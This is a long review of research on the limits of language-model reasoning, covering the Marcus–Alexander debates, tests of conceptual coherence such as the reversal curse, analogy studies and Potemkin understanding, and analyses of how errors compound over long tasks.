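Davis and Marcus found the newer answers less bizarre and less likely to go off topic, but some had got worse. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, there are seven frogs. In 2022, its answer was five. It also failed a question about a photograph that supposedly showed both Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, and Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. The sensible conclusion is that something is wrong with the photograph. GPT-3 answered that it was taken no earlier than 1928, which follows from Warhol's birth but doesn't account for Klimt's death.

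Davis and Marcus also pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but not decline. Chance alone can produce apparent improvement in such a retest. A model that never changes and has an even chance of answering each prompt correctly will, on average, get three right when retested on six prompts it had failed. Alexander's 4.5 is higher, but not by much given that there were only six prompts.

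Alexander (2022) gave a different reply in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, arguing that children make such mistakes too. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. He thinks five-year-olds have the same faculties as adults but use them less well, and that the same might be true of GPT-3. One child is a tiny sample, and a child and a model can get similar scores for different reasons. But the comparison does show that a list of silly answers is not enough to prove that a faculty is missing altogether.

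*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that GPT-4 succeeded on 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. The prompts had been famous for years by then, and one commenter strongly suspected that OpenAI had put them in the training data. Another commenter tried a couple of reworded versions, and GPT-4 did just as well on those. This is only weak evidence against simple memorisation, because so few versions were tested.

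Marcus (2022), in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, had already granted that any given example was becoming more likely to succeed, but he denied that the general problem had gone away. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many new failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to find the failures. Both men expected old failures to disappear and new ones to appear. They disagreed about whether the new ones would keep getting rarer until they hardly mattered, or would always be easy to find in a system without a proper model of the world.

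### The bet

Alexander made a bet about AI-generated pictures with a reader called Vitor. The image models of 2022 often gave a property to the wrong thing. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. GPT-3 had made the same sort of mistake in words when it mixed up which Methodists were leaving their church. Vitor thought that such errors came from the lack of an internal world model, and that eliminating them would be about as hard as any problem in AI.

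Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, sets out the terms of his bet with Vitor. The best image model available on 1 June 2025 would produce ten images for each of five prompts. One prompt asked for a library scene in stained glass, with a raven sitting on a woman's shoulder and holding a key in its beak. Vitor would owe Alexander $100 if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail.

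In June 2022, the best model got none of the five prompts right. Alexander claimed victory that September with pictures from Google's Imagen, but raters at Surge AI accepted its pictures for only one prompt. In January 2024, they accepted pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for two. The raters could be strict. Chen reports in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that most of the red basketballs looked too orange. In June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right, and the judge agreed that Alexander had won.

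Alexander won the bet as written, but its terms allowed any image model, regardless of how it worked, so they didn't test whether making models larger had removed the errors. He also reported that GPT-4o still failed on a harder prompt, in which the fox has lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a long headline and a raven with a key. He compared this to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't keep all of it in mind. He expected models to improve once they could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. He admitted he couldn't prove this.

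Marcus conceded the bet but disputed Alexander's interpretation of it. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds*, Marcus calls compositionality, the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts, his touchstone for AI. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus (2025) argued that five prompts that had been public for three years can't show that a model has mastered compositionality, because a company can train a model on any known example. He asked GPT-4o for a row of five characters, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row.

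Training on the published prompts can't fully explain the progress, though. Marcus himself found that GPT-4o could draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a prompt that was not one of the five. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander (2025) replied that his original post had already dealt with Marcus's objections, and pointed to its passage about the harder prompt. Marcus predicts that failures of this kind will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

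## Do a model's concepts fit together into one structure?

Marcus and Davis mostly judged GPT-3 by single answers to unrelated prompts. An argument is more demanding because it uses the same concept repeatedly in different ways. An essay on banning cars might define a taxi, compare taxis with buses, criticise the kerb space taxis take up, and then draw a conclusion about them. If the writer's idea of a taxi shifts between these sentences, each sentence may sound reasonable even though the argument fails.

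Lake and Murphy explain why people can usually rely on their concepts to remain stable. They defend the predominant view in psychology, that a word points to a concept and the concept belongs to a network of knowledge about the world. In their example, Marjorie says she can't come to a reception because of Fred, then adds that Fred is her dog. Her listener knows that someone has to feed a dog and let it out, so he can work out why she can't come.

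One concept therefore has to serve many purposes. Lake and Murphy argue that any account of word meaning must explain how people do five things: describe what they see, choose words to suit their goals, follow instructions, understand new combinations such as "apartment dog", and change their beliefs because of what someone tells them (for example, that dolphins are mammals). They grant that language models capture similarity between words fairly well, but argue that the models depend too much on patterns in text to do these five things. They were writing in 2020, and language models now routinely follow instructions. Their account still suggests testing whether a model's answers to different kinds of questions about a concept agree, as they should if a single concept lies behind all the uses of a word.

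### Three ways of asking about tools and reptiles

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, ran this test on 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They estimated how similar these 30 things are to each other with three tasks:

- **Features.** Belgian students had listed features of each thing in Dutch, and four raters had checked every feature against every thing. Things with more features in common count as more similar.
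- **Triplets.** Eighteen American online workers chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third.
- **Pair ratings.** Ten American online workers rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs on a scale from 1 to 7.

Each task produces a map on which similar things lie close together. Suresh and colleagues scored the match between maps from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in distances on one map that also appears on the other. They then gave GPT-3 the same three tasks. For the features task, GPT-3 first listed features and then answered a yes-or-no question about every combination of a thing and a feature, including odd ones such as whether an alligator has wheels.

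| Maps compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and pair ratings | 0.84 | Below 0.5 |
| Triplets and pair ratings | 0.72 | Below 0.5 |

The human maps agree well with one another even though they come from different tasks, languages and countries. GPT-3's maps agree much less, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that the model may have no stable conceptual core. GPT-3 computes its representation of a word from the surrounding text, so a task's instructions may change how it represents "hammer".

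But most of the disagreement in the table comes from the pair ratings. GPT-3's features and triplets agree with each other as well as people's triplets and pair ratings do, and both fit the human data well. GPT-3's features account for 89% of the variation in the human features map, while its pair ratings account for only 51% of the variation in the human pair ratings. GPT-3 may have been bad at expressing similarity as a number from 1 to 7. A person who knew all about tools but misunderstood the scale would produce the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-3's concepts fail to fit together or whether it only used the scale badly.

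The comparison with people is also slightly unfair. The human maps combine answers from many people, which smooths out individual lapses, and nobody did all three tasks, so the figure of 0.96 doesn't measure how consistent any one person is. Still, when Suresh and colleagues had some models write out a chain of thought first, only some of them became more consistent, and none came close to the human level.

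### If a wug is a robin, can it fly?

Arguments depend more often on category membership than on similarity. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) used made-up animals to test whether language models attribute a category's properties to its members.

The first test measured what the models knew about real things. For each property, a model passed if it gave the property a higher probability after a noun it applies to than after one it doesn't. For example, "can fly" should be more probable after "a robin" than after "a penguin". Guessing would score 50%. Models did well when the two things had little in common, such as a bear and a bottle for "can breathe", but much worse when they were similar, such as a walrus and a shark for "is a mammal".

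Misra and colleagues then introduced a nonsense word, "wug". A model should assign a higher probability to "a wug can fly" if the text introduces a wug as a robin than if it introduces it as a penguin. In the hardest version, the text also mentions a second made-up animal, a dax, and the model has to assign the property to the right one. They ran all the tests on 22 models with up to 6 billion parameters and tested GPT-3 on a smaller sample of 1,200 pairs per test.

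| Text before "can fly" | Average of 22 models | Largest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug" | 69% | About 91% |
| "A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug" | 59% | Lower, closer to 50% |
| "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug" | 47% | Below 50% |

The drop in the last row is surprising because the text contains everything the model needs. A model that couldn't tell which animal was which would score about 50%. GPT-3 scored below that, so something was biasing it towards the wrong animal. The cause is probably distance, since the penguin is now the last animal mentioned before the conclusion. GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, fell as much as 26 points below chance in this condition, and larger models of its type did worse than smaller ones. But distance is probably not the whole explanation, because the largest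 GPT-3 did worse than a smaller version when the robin came last, even though a preference for the most recent animal would have helped it.

The good scores without a dax also call for some caution. When a model wrongly preferred the flying penguin to the flying robin, it still gave the right answer about the wug 41% of the time. These answers can't have come from applying correct knowledge about robins. Misra and colleagues suspect that the models often relied on associations between words, such as "robin" and "fly". Such associations are enough when the text mentions one animal, but they don't help a model decide between two.

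Misra and colleagues didn't give the test to people, and they acknowledge that people might get distracted too. They also gave the models no instructions or worked examples, which psychologists would normally give their subjects. Versions of GPT-3 trained further on instructions and human feedback did no better overall, but they were also given only the bare sentences.

This result from a test about robins is relevant to essay writing. An essay that weighs two proposals discusses both together and has to match each advantage and drawback to the right one. GPT-3 made the same kind of mistake in its article about the Methodist split.

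### Facts that work in only one direction

If a model's knowledge formed a single structure, the model should be able to recall a fact starting from any of the concepts in it. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can answer both "Who is Valentina Tereshkova?" and "Who was the first woman in space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't answer both.

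Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on short sentences about invented celebrities, so the facts couldn't have been in its earlier training data. Some sentences put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. The researchers then asked GPT-3 for the description given the name, and for the name given the description.

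| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps the order | Correct when it reverses the order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50% | 0% |
| Description first | 97% | 0.1% |

Given a description, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same set. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Adding facts about other celebrities in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can be reversed, didn't help either.

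The explanation Berglund and colleagues offer, which they call a brief sketch, follows from how training works. Training makes each token more probable given the tokens before it, and the gradient specifies how to adjust each parameter to achieve this. For the sentence about Daphne Barrington, training therefore raises

P(the director of "A Journey Through Time" | Daphne Barrington is)

while the reversed question depends on

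P(Daphne Barrington | the director of "A Journey Through Time" is)

These are probabilities of different strings of words, so raising one doesn't mathematically require the other to rise. The adjustment may well add something about the film to the model's representation of Barrington, because that helps to predict the rest of the sentence. Adding Barrington to the representation of the film wouldn't help in the same way, because the name comes before the film in the sentence. The result is rather like a telephone directory, which makes it easy to find a person's number but not to find whose number it is.

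Real text often states a fact in both orders, so a model could still, in principle, learn that seeing one order makes the other more likely. Berglund and colleagues found no sign that GPT-3 had learned this for new facts.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained. Training may also have made GPT-4 avoid questions about private individuals, although the researchers saw the same gap in base models that had no such training.

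The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. If the user writes that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" and then asks who composed it, the model can answer because the name and the title are both in the text, and it can use either to find the other instead of retrieving the name from its parameters. So the reversal curse can't explain why an essay contradicts its own opening, as long as the opening is still within the context window. It could explain why a model overlooks a relevant fact from its training that would have strengthened or refuted the argument. But having the facts in the prompt doesn't guarantee success, as the wugs and daxes show.

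Later work supports the idea that the training method causes the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which is trained to predict the next token, with GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks in a text. On one reversal task, Llama scored 0% and GLM about 80%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, with names kept intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. So the curse seems to come from training on text in one direction, not from a general inability to represent that two descriptions fit the same person.

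### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

The most favourable evidence about GPT-3's grasp of relations comes from analogies. Brown and colleagues found that the model was good at analogy questions from an old college entrance exam. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) later compared a newer version, text-davinci-003, with people on a wider range of problems.

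One set of problems was new, so the answers couldn't have been in the training text. Each problem was a three-by-three grid of digits with the last cell missing, and the digits might, for example, go up by two along each row. GPT-3 did better than the average student at the University of California, Los Angeles, although the best student got everything right. GPT-3 also beat the student average on letter strings. In these problems, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". In a variant, "a b c" becomes "a b d", and the same change turns "cold cool warm" into "cold cool hot".

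Students did clearly better than GPT-3 with stories. The task was to read one story and choose which of two others was analogous to it. Both candidates had events that matched the original, but only one had the same pattern of causes and effects. GPT-3 usually chose correctly when the stories were about similar things. When they were about different things, its choices were not reliably better than guessing. Writers who argue by analogy often have to match causes and effects across different subjects, for example when comparing traffic in a city with water in a pipe. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 in a preliminary test.

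In an informal test, GPT-3 was asked how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. It missed the standard solution, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. It found the solution after reading a story about a general who splits up his army and attacks a fortress along several roads. When two irrelevant stories were added, GPT-3 missed the solution again until it was prompted to consider the earlier stories. People show the same pattern, so failing to use a relevant analogy doesn't mean being unable to understand it.

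Critics suspected that GPT-3 did well on letter-string analogies because the alphabet is so common in its training text. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, changed the order of the letters, and Lewis and Mitchell ran similar tests. If the alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n, and "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then "b f z t" should become "b f z n". The rule is still to replace the last letter with the one that follows it in the alphabet, but having memorised the usual order no longer helps. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both did worse on such problems.

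In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued in reply that the new problems require counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models are known to do badly, and that failing them is therefore weak evidence about analogical reasoning. They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It wrote code to find the position of each letter and then did about as well as people. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people. Many of its mistakes followed a valid but simpler rule, as did many of people's mistakes.

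Lewis and Mitchell (2024) reject this explanation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. One can solve such a problem by seeing which letter comes next, without knowing that b is the sixth letter. They also think counting goes against the spirit of these puzzles.

Without code, GPT-4 was told to give only the answer, whereas with code it usually wrote out a long chain of thought as well. Its better score with code could therefore come from running the code, writing out the steps, or both. Either way, GPT-4 could work out the rule for itself in an alphabet it had never seen, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only repeats familiar sequences. But it needed help to apply that rule as reliably as people do.

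Other researchers have looked for relational structure inside the models. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which cites both of Webb and colleagues' papers, argues that such structure emerges and helps models draw inferences from their prompts. That could be true even if a model's answers are inconsistent across tasks, because the model may build different structures for different prompts.

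### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Newer models almost always explain common concepts correctly, so recent tests check whether they can also use them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, the model recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

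Mancoridis and colleagues think such cases undermine using human exams to test language models. Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. They define an interpretation of a concept as a rule that labels each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and call the correct rule f\*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with f\* on all of S agrees with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with f\* on all of S but disagrees somewhere else. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

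Mancoridis and colleagues took a correct definition as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. They then had to judge whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example of their own, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The failure rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The 0.55 is double the actual error rate, scaled so that 1 stands for guessing, so the models got a little over a quarter of those questions wrong.

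These error rates are still high for someone who has just defined the concept correctly, but they don't prove that the models fail in ways people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no competent person would make, but they didn't measure how often people who can define a concept misapply it. For the psychological biases, the models judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts supplied the correct answers. Many students who can define the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with an expert about whether a particular post is an example of it.

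A definition may also be a poor keystone, since students can memorize one. In response to this objection, Mancoridis and colleagues added correct answers about examples to the keystone, which improved the results only modestly. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then got ten further questions right. A model that gets each question right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would do that only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). On this test, a model that makes occasional mistakes therefore looks much like one that doesn't understand the concept.

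They also used an automatic method, in which a model answers an exam question, writes related questions, answers those and grades its own answers. Any wrong grade counts as a failure of understanding. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly wrote that they are third cousins, but rejected that answer when grading it. This is inconsistent, but the model may know what a cousin is and have miscounted the generations. The method can't distinguish such slips from confusion about the concept.

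In the most direct check on consistency, a model tried to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified its own output in a separate conversation. The table gives error rates for four of the models, without the doubling.

| Model | Wrong about given examples | Wrong when producing examples | Wrong when editing | Disagrees with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
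| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |

DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which are reasoning models that write a long chain of thought before they answer, almost never contradicted their own examples. This fits the idea that thinking at length makes a model more consistent, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did nearly as well, so thinking at length can't be the only way to achieve consistency. DeepSeek-R1 also failed more than half of the editing tasks despite its consistency, which suggests that it often applied a concept consistently but incorrectly.

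Mancoridis and colleagues describe their results as evidence of incoherent concepts, which seems fair for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1's results more likely reflect a stable misunderstanding or difficulty with the editing task itself. All the models they tested came out in 2024 or early 2025, so the error rates are weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

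## Do small errors add up until the argument fails?

The simplest explanation of why GPT-3 could write a good paragraph but not a good essay is that an essay gives it more chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, the step accuracy. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so a mistake at one makes a mistake at the next neither more nor less likely. The model then gets through all n steps without a mistake with probability

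P(no mistake) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

To find the length at which half of all runs have failed, set pⁿ equal to ½ and solve for n:

n = ln ½ / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the approximation holds when p is close to 1.

| Step accuracy | Half of all runs have failed by | Runs that survive 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | step 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | step 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | step 693 | 90% |

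A model that gets each step right 99% of the time looks reliable in a short answer but usually fails over a hundred steps. Cutting its error rate to a tenth lets it manage tasks ten times as long, though someone who saw only short answers would hardly notice the improvement.

The formula doesn't specify what a step is, and the choice greatly changes the result for an essay. A 1,500-word essay has about 2,000 tokens but perhaps 80 sentences. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of writing it without a mistake is 14% if a step is a token and 92% if it is a sentence.

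Longer texts fail more often, but this is also weak evidence for this account, because a short memory or a poor grasp of the topic would have the same effect. Unlike those explanations, this account implies that the risk of failure stays constant, so a text that has gone well for 50 steps should be exactly as likely to fail in the next ten as it was in the first ten.

### LeCun's argument

In a 2023 talk, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against generating text token by token. He reasoned that if each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, an answer of n tokens stays acceptable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially towards zero as the answer gets longer. He concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

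The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on its premises. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They explicitly assume that every step has the same chance of being correct, independent of the other steps, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the whole task. They make these assumptions only to build intuition and drop them in their experiments.

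In prose, probably not every error is fatal. If an essay against a car ban continues "The city should therefore" with "keep" instead of "not", it can go on to say "keep its centre open to cars", which is the same position. At most points in an essay, many different tokens would work. An error is dangerous at the few points where one token decides which side the text takes, and an essay twice as long need not have twice as many of them.

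Errors are also not always permanent. Suppose a model makes a mistake at 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes. The rate of uncorrected mistakes is then 0.1%, so the step accuracy is in effect 99.9% and the half-way point moves from step 69 to step 693. Another remedy is to try each step three times and take the majority answer, which goes wrong only if at least two tries do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

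This moves the halfway point to about step 2,300. But it works only if the tries are independent. If the model misunderstands something, it may give the same wrong answer three times.

Both remedies leave a small, fixed error rate, so the success rate still falls towards zero in the end. This changes if the model can recover from a mistake at any later point. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, analysed this case. Let sₙ be the probability that the model's result is correct after n steps, ε the probability of going wrong, and c the probability of getting from a wrong result back to a right one. Then

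sₙ = (1 − ε) × sₙ₋₁ + c × (1 − sₙ₋₁)

The first term covers runs that were right and stayed right, and the second covers runs that were wrong and recovered. As n grows, sₙ approaches c / (c + ε) instead of falling to zero. With an error rate of 1% per step, a model that recovers from 1% of wrong states per step is eventually right half the time, and one that recovers from 9% is eventually right 90% of the time.

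Dziri and colleagues draw a pessimistic conclusion because they assume that c is much smaller than ε. In their proof, recovery means reaching the right result by chance from a wrong one. This assumption is reasonable for a long multiplication that nobody checks, but less so for a writer who can reread the page. Dziri and colleagues also point out that the proof applies to any method that is accurate but not perfect. It would therefore apply to a person doing sums without checking them, not only to token-by-token generation.

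Newer proofs have the same weakness. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Liao, 2026) derives that a model's ability to tell the right conclusion from its opposite declines exponentially, but it assumes that this ability shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step. *Limited Reasoning Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a maximum length for a chain of reasoning by assuming that each step magnifies earlier errors. The limits follow if these assumptions hold, but only experiments can show whether they do.

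### Sound steps in the wrong direction

Press and colleagues studied two-step chains, the shortest possible. A model may know that Bizet composed *Carmen* and that Bizet was born in 1838, but fail to say when the composer of *Carmen* was born. They called this the compositionality gap. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) define the gap as the difference between the success rate on the combined task and the product of the success rates on its parts, and report that it doesn't shrink as models get larger.

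If errors only compound, a model's success rate on a combined question should be the product of its success rates on the parts. A model that gets each of two facts right 90% of the time, independently, should answer the combined question correctly 81% of the time. The gap is how far the model falls short of 81%. Compounding errors can't explain that shortfall, so something must also go wrong when the model joins the two facts.

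*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) tested longer chains of reasoning on DeepMind's Gopher language models. The models did fairly well when a conclusion followed in a single step. They did worse when the text contained irrelevant facts, and worse still when the question needed several steps. On 38 multiple-choice logic tasks, even the largest model, with 280 billion parameters, averaged only 13.6% above chance.

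Creswell and colleagues split each reasoning step in two. The model first selects a few facts from the text that seem useful for the question. It then draws a conclusion from those facts alone, without seeing the question, and a program adds the conclusion to the text before the next round. On ten tasks, a version of Gopher with 7 billion parameters got 59% right this way, compared with 41% when it wrote out a chain of thought and 3% when it answered directly.

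The 3% makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the model had to produce the exact words of the expected answer. When it could pick from a list of options instead, it got 57% right without any help. Guessing also scores better on a list, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the exact-wording requirement must have caused some of the failures in the first test.

A later experiment by Creswell and colleagues shows more about where the errors come from. They trained one copy of the model to select facts and another to draw conclusions. The copy that drew conclusions was more than 99% accurate on new examples after 300 rounds of training. The copy that selected facts trained for 40,000 rounds and still did worse on problems that needed more steps. Choosing the first fact in a long chain requires knowing roughly where the chain is going, whereas drawing a conclusion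 from two facts does not.

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, found the same weakness in GPT-3. They generated short logic problems about made-up categories so that the model couldn't rely on what it knew about real ones. One of their examples does use real categories. Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, carnivores are mammals, and mammals are vertebrates. Is it true that Fae is not herbivorous? The model saw eight solved examples and then wrote its own proof. A program checked whether each sentence of the proof followed from earlier ones and whether it led towards the answer.

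In the hardest problems with made-up categories, which needed five steps, 93% of the steps that an improved version of GPT-3 wrote were strictly valid and about 6% were invalid. At that rate, about 74% of five-step proofs should contain no invalid steps (0.941⁵), and these should succeed if invalid steps are the only cause of failure. But accuracy on five-step problems fell to chance when the facts were listed in the reverse of the order the proof needs. The comparison is rough because the 6% also includes problems in the easier order. But reversing the list doesn't change the number of steps, so the accumulation of small errors alone doesn't explain why the order matters.

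Most of the failed proofs first went wrong at a step that was valid but useless. For example, after establishing that Fae is a carnivore, the model might write that Fae is a mammal and then that Fae is a vertebrate. Both are true, but neither helps show what Fae eats. The model sometimes returned to useful steps, but the longer it went without one, the less likely it was to return. This also contradicts the simple account, which assumes that earlier steps don't affect later ones.

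The passage about banning cars in the first section has a similar fault. A writer who checks only that each sentence fits the one before can drift off the subject, or reach the opposite conclusion, without making an invalid inference. Raising the accuracy of single inferences from 99% to 99.9% would do little to prevent this. However, Saparov and He tested only one rule of inference and proofs of up to five steps, so applying their result to essays is an extrapolation.

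A wrong turn doesn't always make the argument fail either. In an example from Creswell and colleagues, the question was about the colour of a lion, and the model began by working out that swans are often grey. This didn't help, but it did no harm because the model still had all the original facts, and it went on to find the relevant one about lions.

### Multiplication and logic puzzles

Dziri and colleagues looked for compounding errors directly, using tasks where every intermediate result can be checked. These included long multiplication and Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out details such as who lives in which house and who keeps which pet. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4, as of early 2023, got 59% of three-digit multiplications right. On both tasks, accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

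They compared each written solution with the correct one and sorted the mistakes into local errors, where the model computes something wrongly from correct inputs, and propagation errors, where it computes correctly from an input that was already wrong. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, as one would expect if a few early mistakes spoil everything that depends on them. Of the experiments from that period, this one best supports the compounding account.

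Other results in the same study are harder to explain by small errors adding up. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training included every intermediate step. If the model were equally accurate at every step, a slightly larger problem should be only slightly harder. For example, a model that gets 99% of 20-step problems right should get about 98.5% of 30-step problems right. The model must therefore have become much less accurate at each step on problems of unfamiliar sizes.

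Some wrong steps also had no effect on the final answer. Among GPT-3's correct answers when multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit one, a size it had not trained on, 82% had at least one mistake in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many products from its earlier training text. If so, its answers didn't depend on the working, and it hadn't usefully repaired its mistakes. The equivalent in an essay would be a familiar conclusion that the argument doesn't support.

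### What a model's own mistakes do to the next step

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, so that only the number of steps makes it hard. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

Nearly all the models the researchers tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of this group, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy were the same on every turn, making a mistake in half of its runs by turn 15 would mean an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, well below what it achieved at the start. When the researchers measured each turn separately, they found that accuracy did fall as the task went on.

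This could have happened simply because the conversation got longer. To test that, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that all of them were correct in some conversations and a chosen share were wrong in others. They measured accuracy at turn 100 in every conversation to keep the length the same. The model made more errors when its earlier answers contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

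Larger models handled long tasks better. Several with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if everything before it was correct. But their own earlier errors still made them more likely to make new ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction is the cause. A model that has learned to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. The repetition loops that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2 arose in a similar way.

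If the same holds for essays, the simple account is too optimistic about GPT-3. After one bad inference, the text would resemble the work of someone who argues badly, and the most likely continuation would be another bad inference. A text with no mistakes so far would be less likely than average to go wrong next. Mistakes would therefore cluster in some essays and be absent from others. But adding numbers is very different from arguing about buses, and nobody has run the experiment on essays.

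Reasoning models did not have this problem. Qwen3 models that write a long chain of thought were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at the task rather than for continuing the text plausibly. The other is that the chains of thought from earlier turns were no longer in the conversation, and the models worked out each new turn without referring to their old answers. The second reason would be less encouraging for essays, because a writer who ignores the earlier pages can't keep to the commitments made there.

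The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column gives the constant step accuracy that would produce each result, calculated from pⁿ = 0.8.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

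GPT-5 managed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their implied accuracies differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The compounding formula explains how models that look equally good on short questions can differ so much on long tasks. But the implied accuracies are only averages. The models may have checked their sums along the way, or added the numbers in groups instead of one after another.

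### A million easy steps and one hard one

If errors are independent and rare, voting should make very long tasks possible, and Meyerson and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

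Their system made a separate request to a language model for each move, threw out answers that looked suspicious, and kept asking until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. It completed more than a million steps without an error. To have even a 50% chance of doing that, a system must average fewer than one mistake per 1.5 million moves. The models still produced every answer token by token, so LeCun's argument can't hold for every system built on token-by-token generation.

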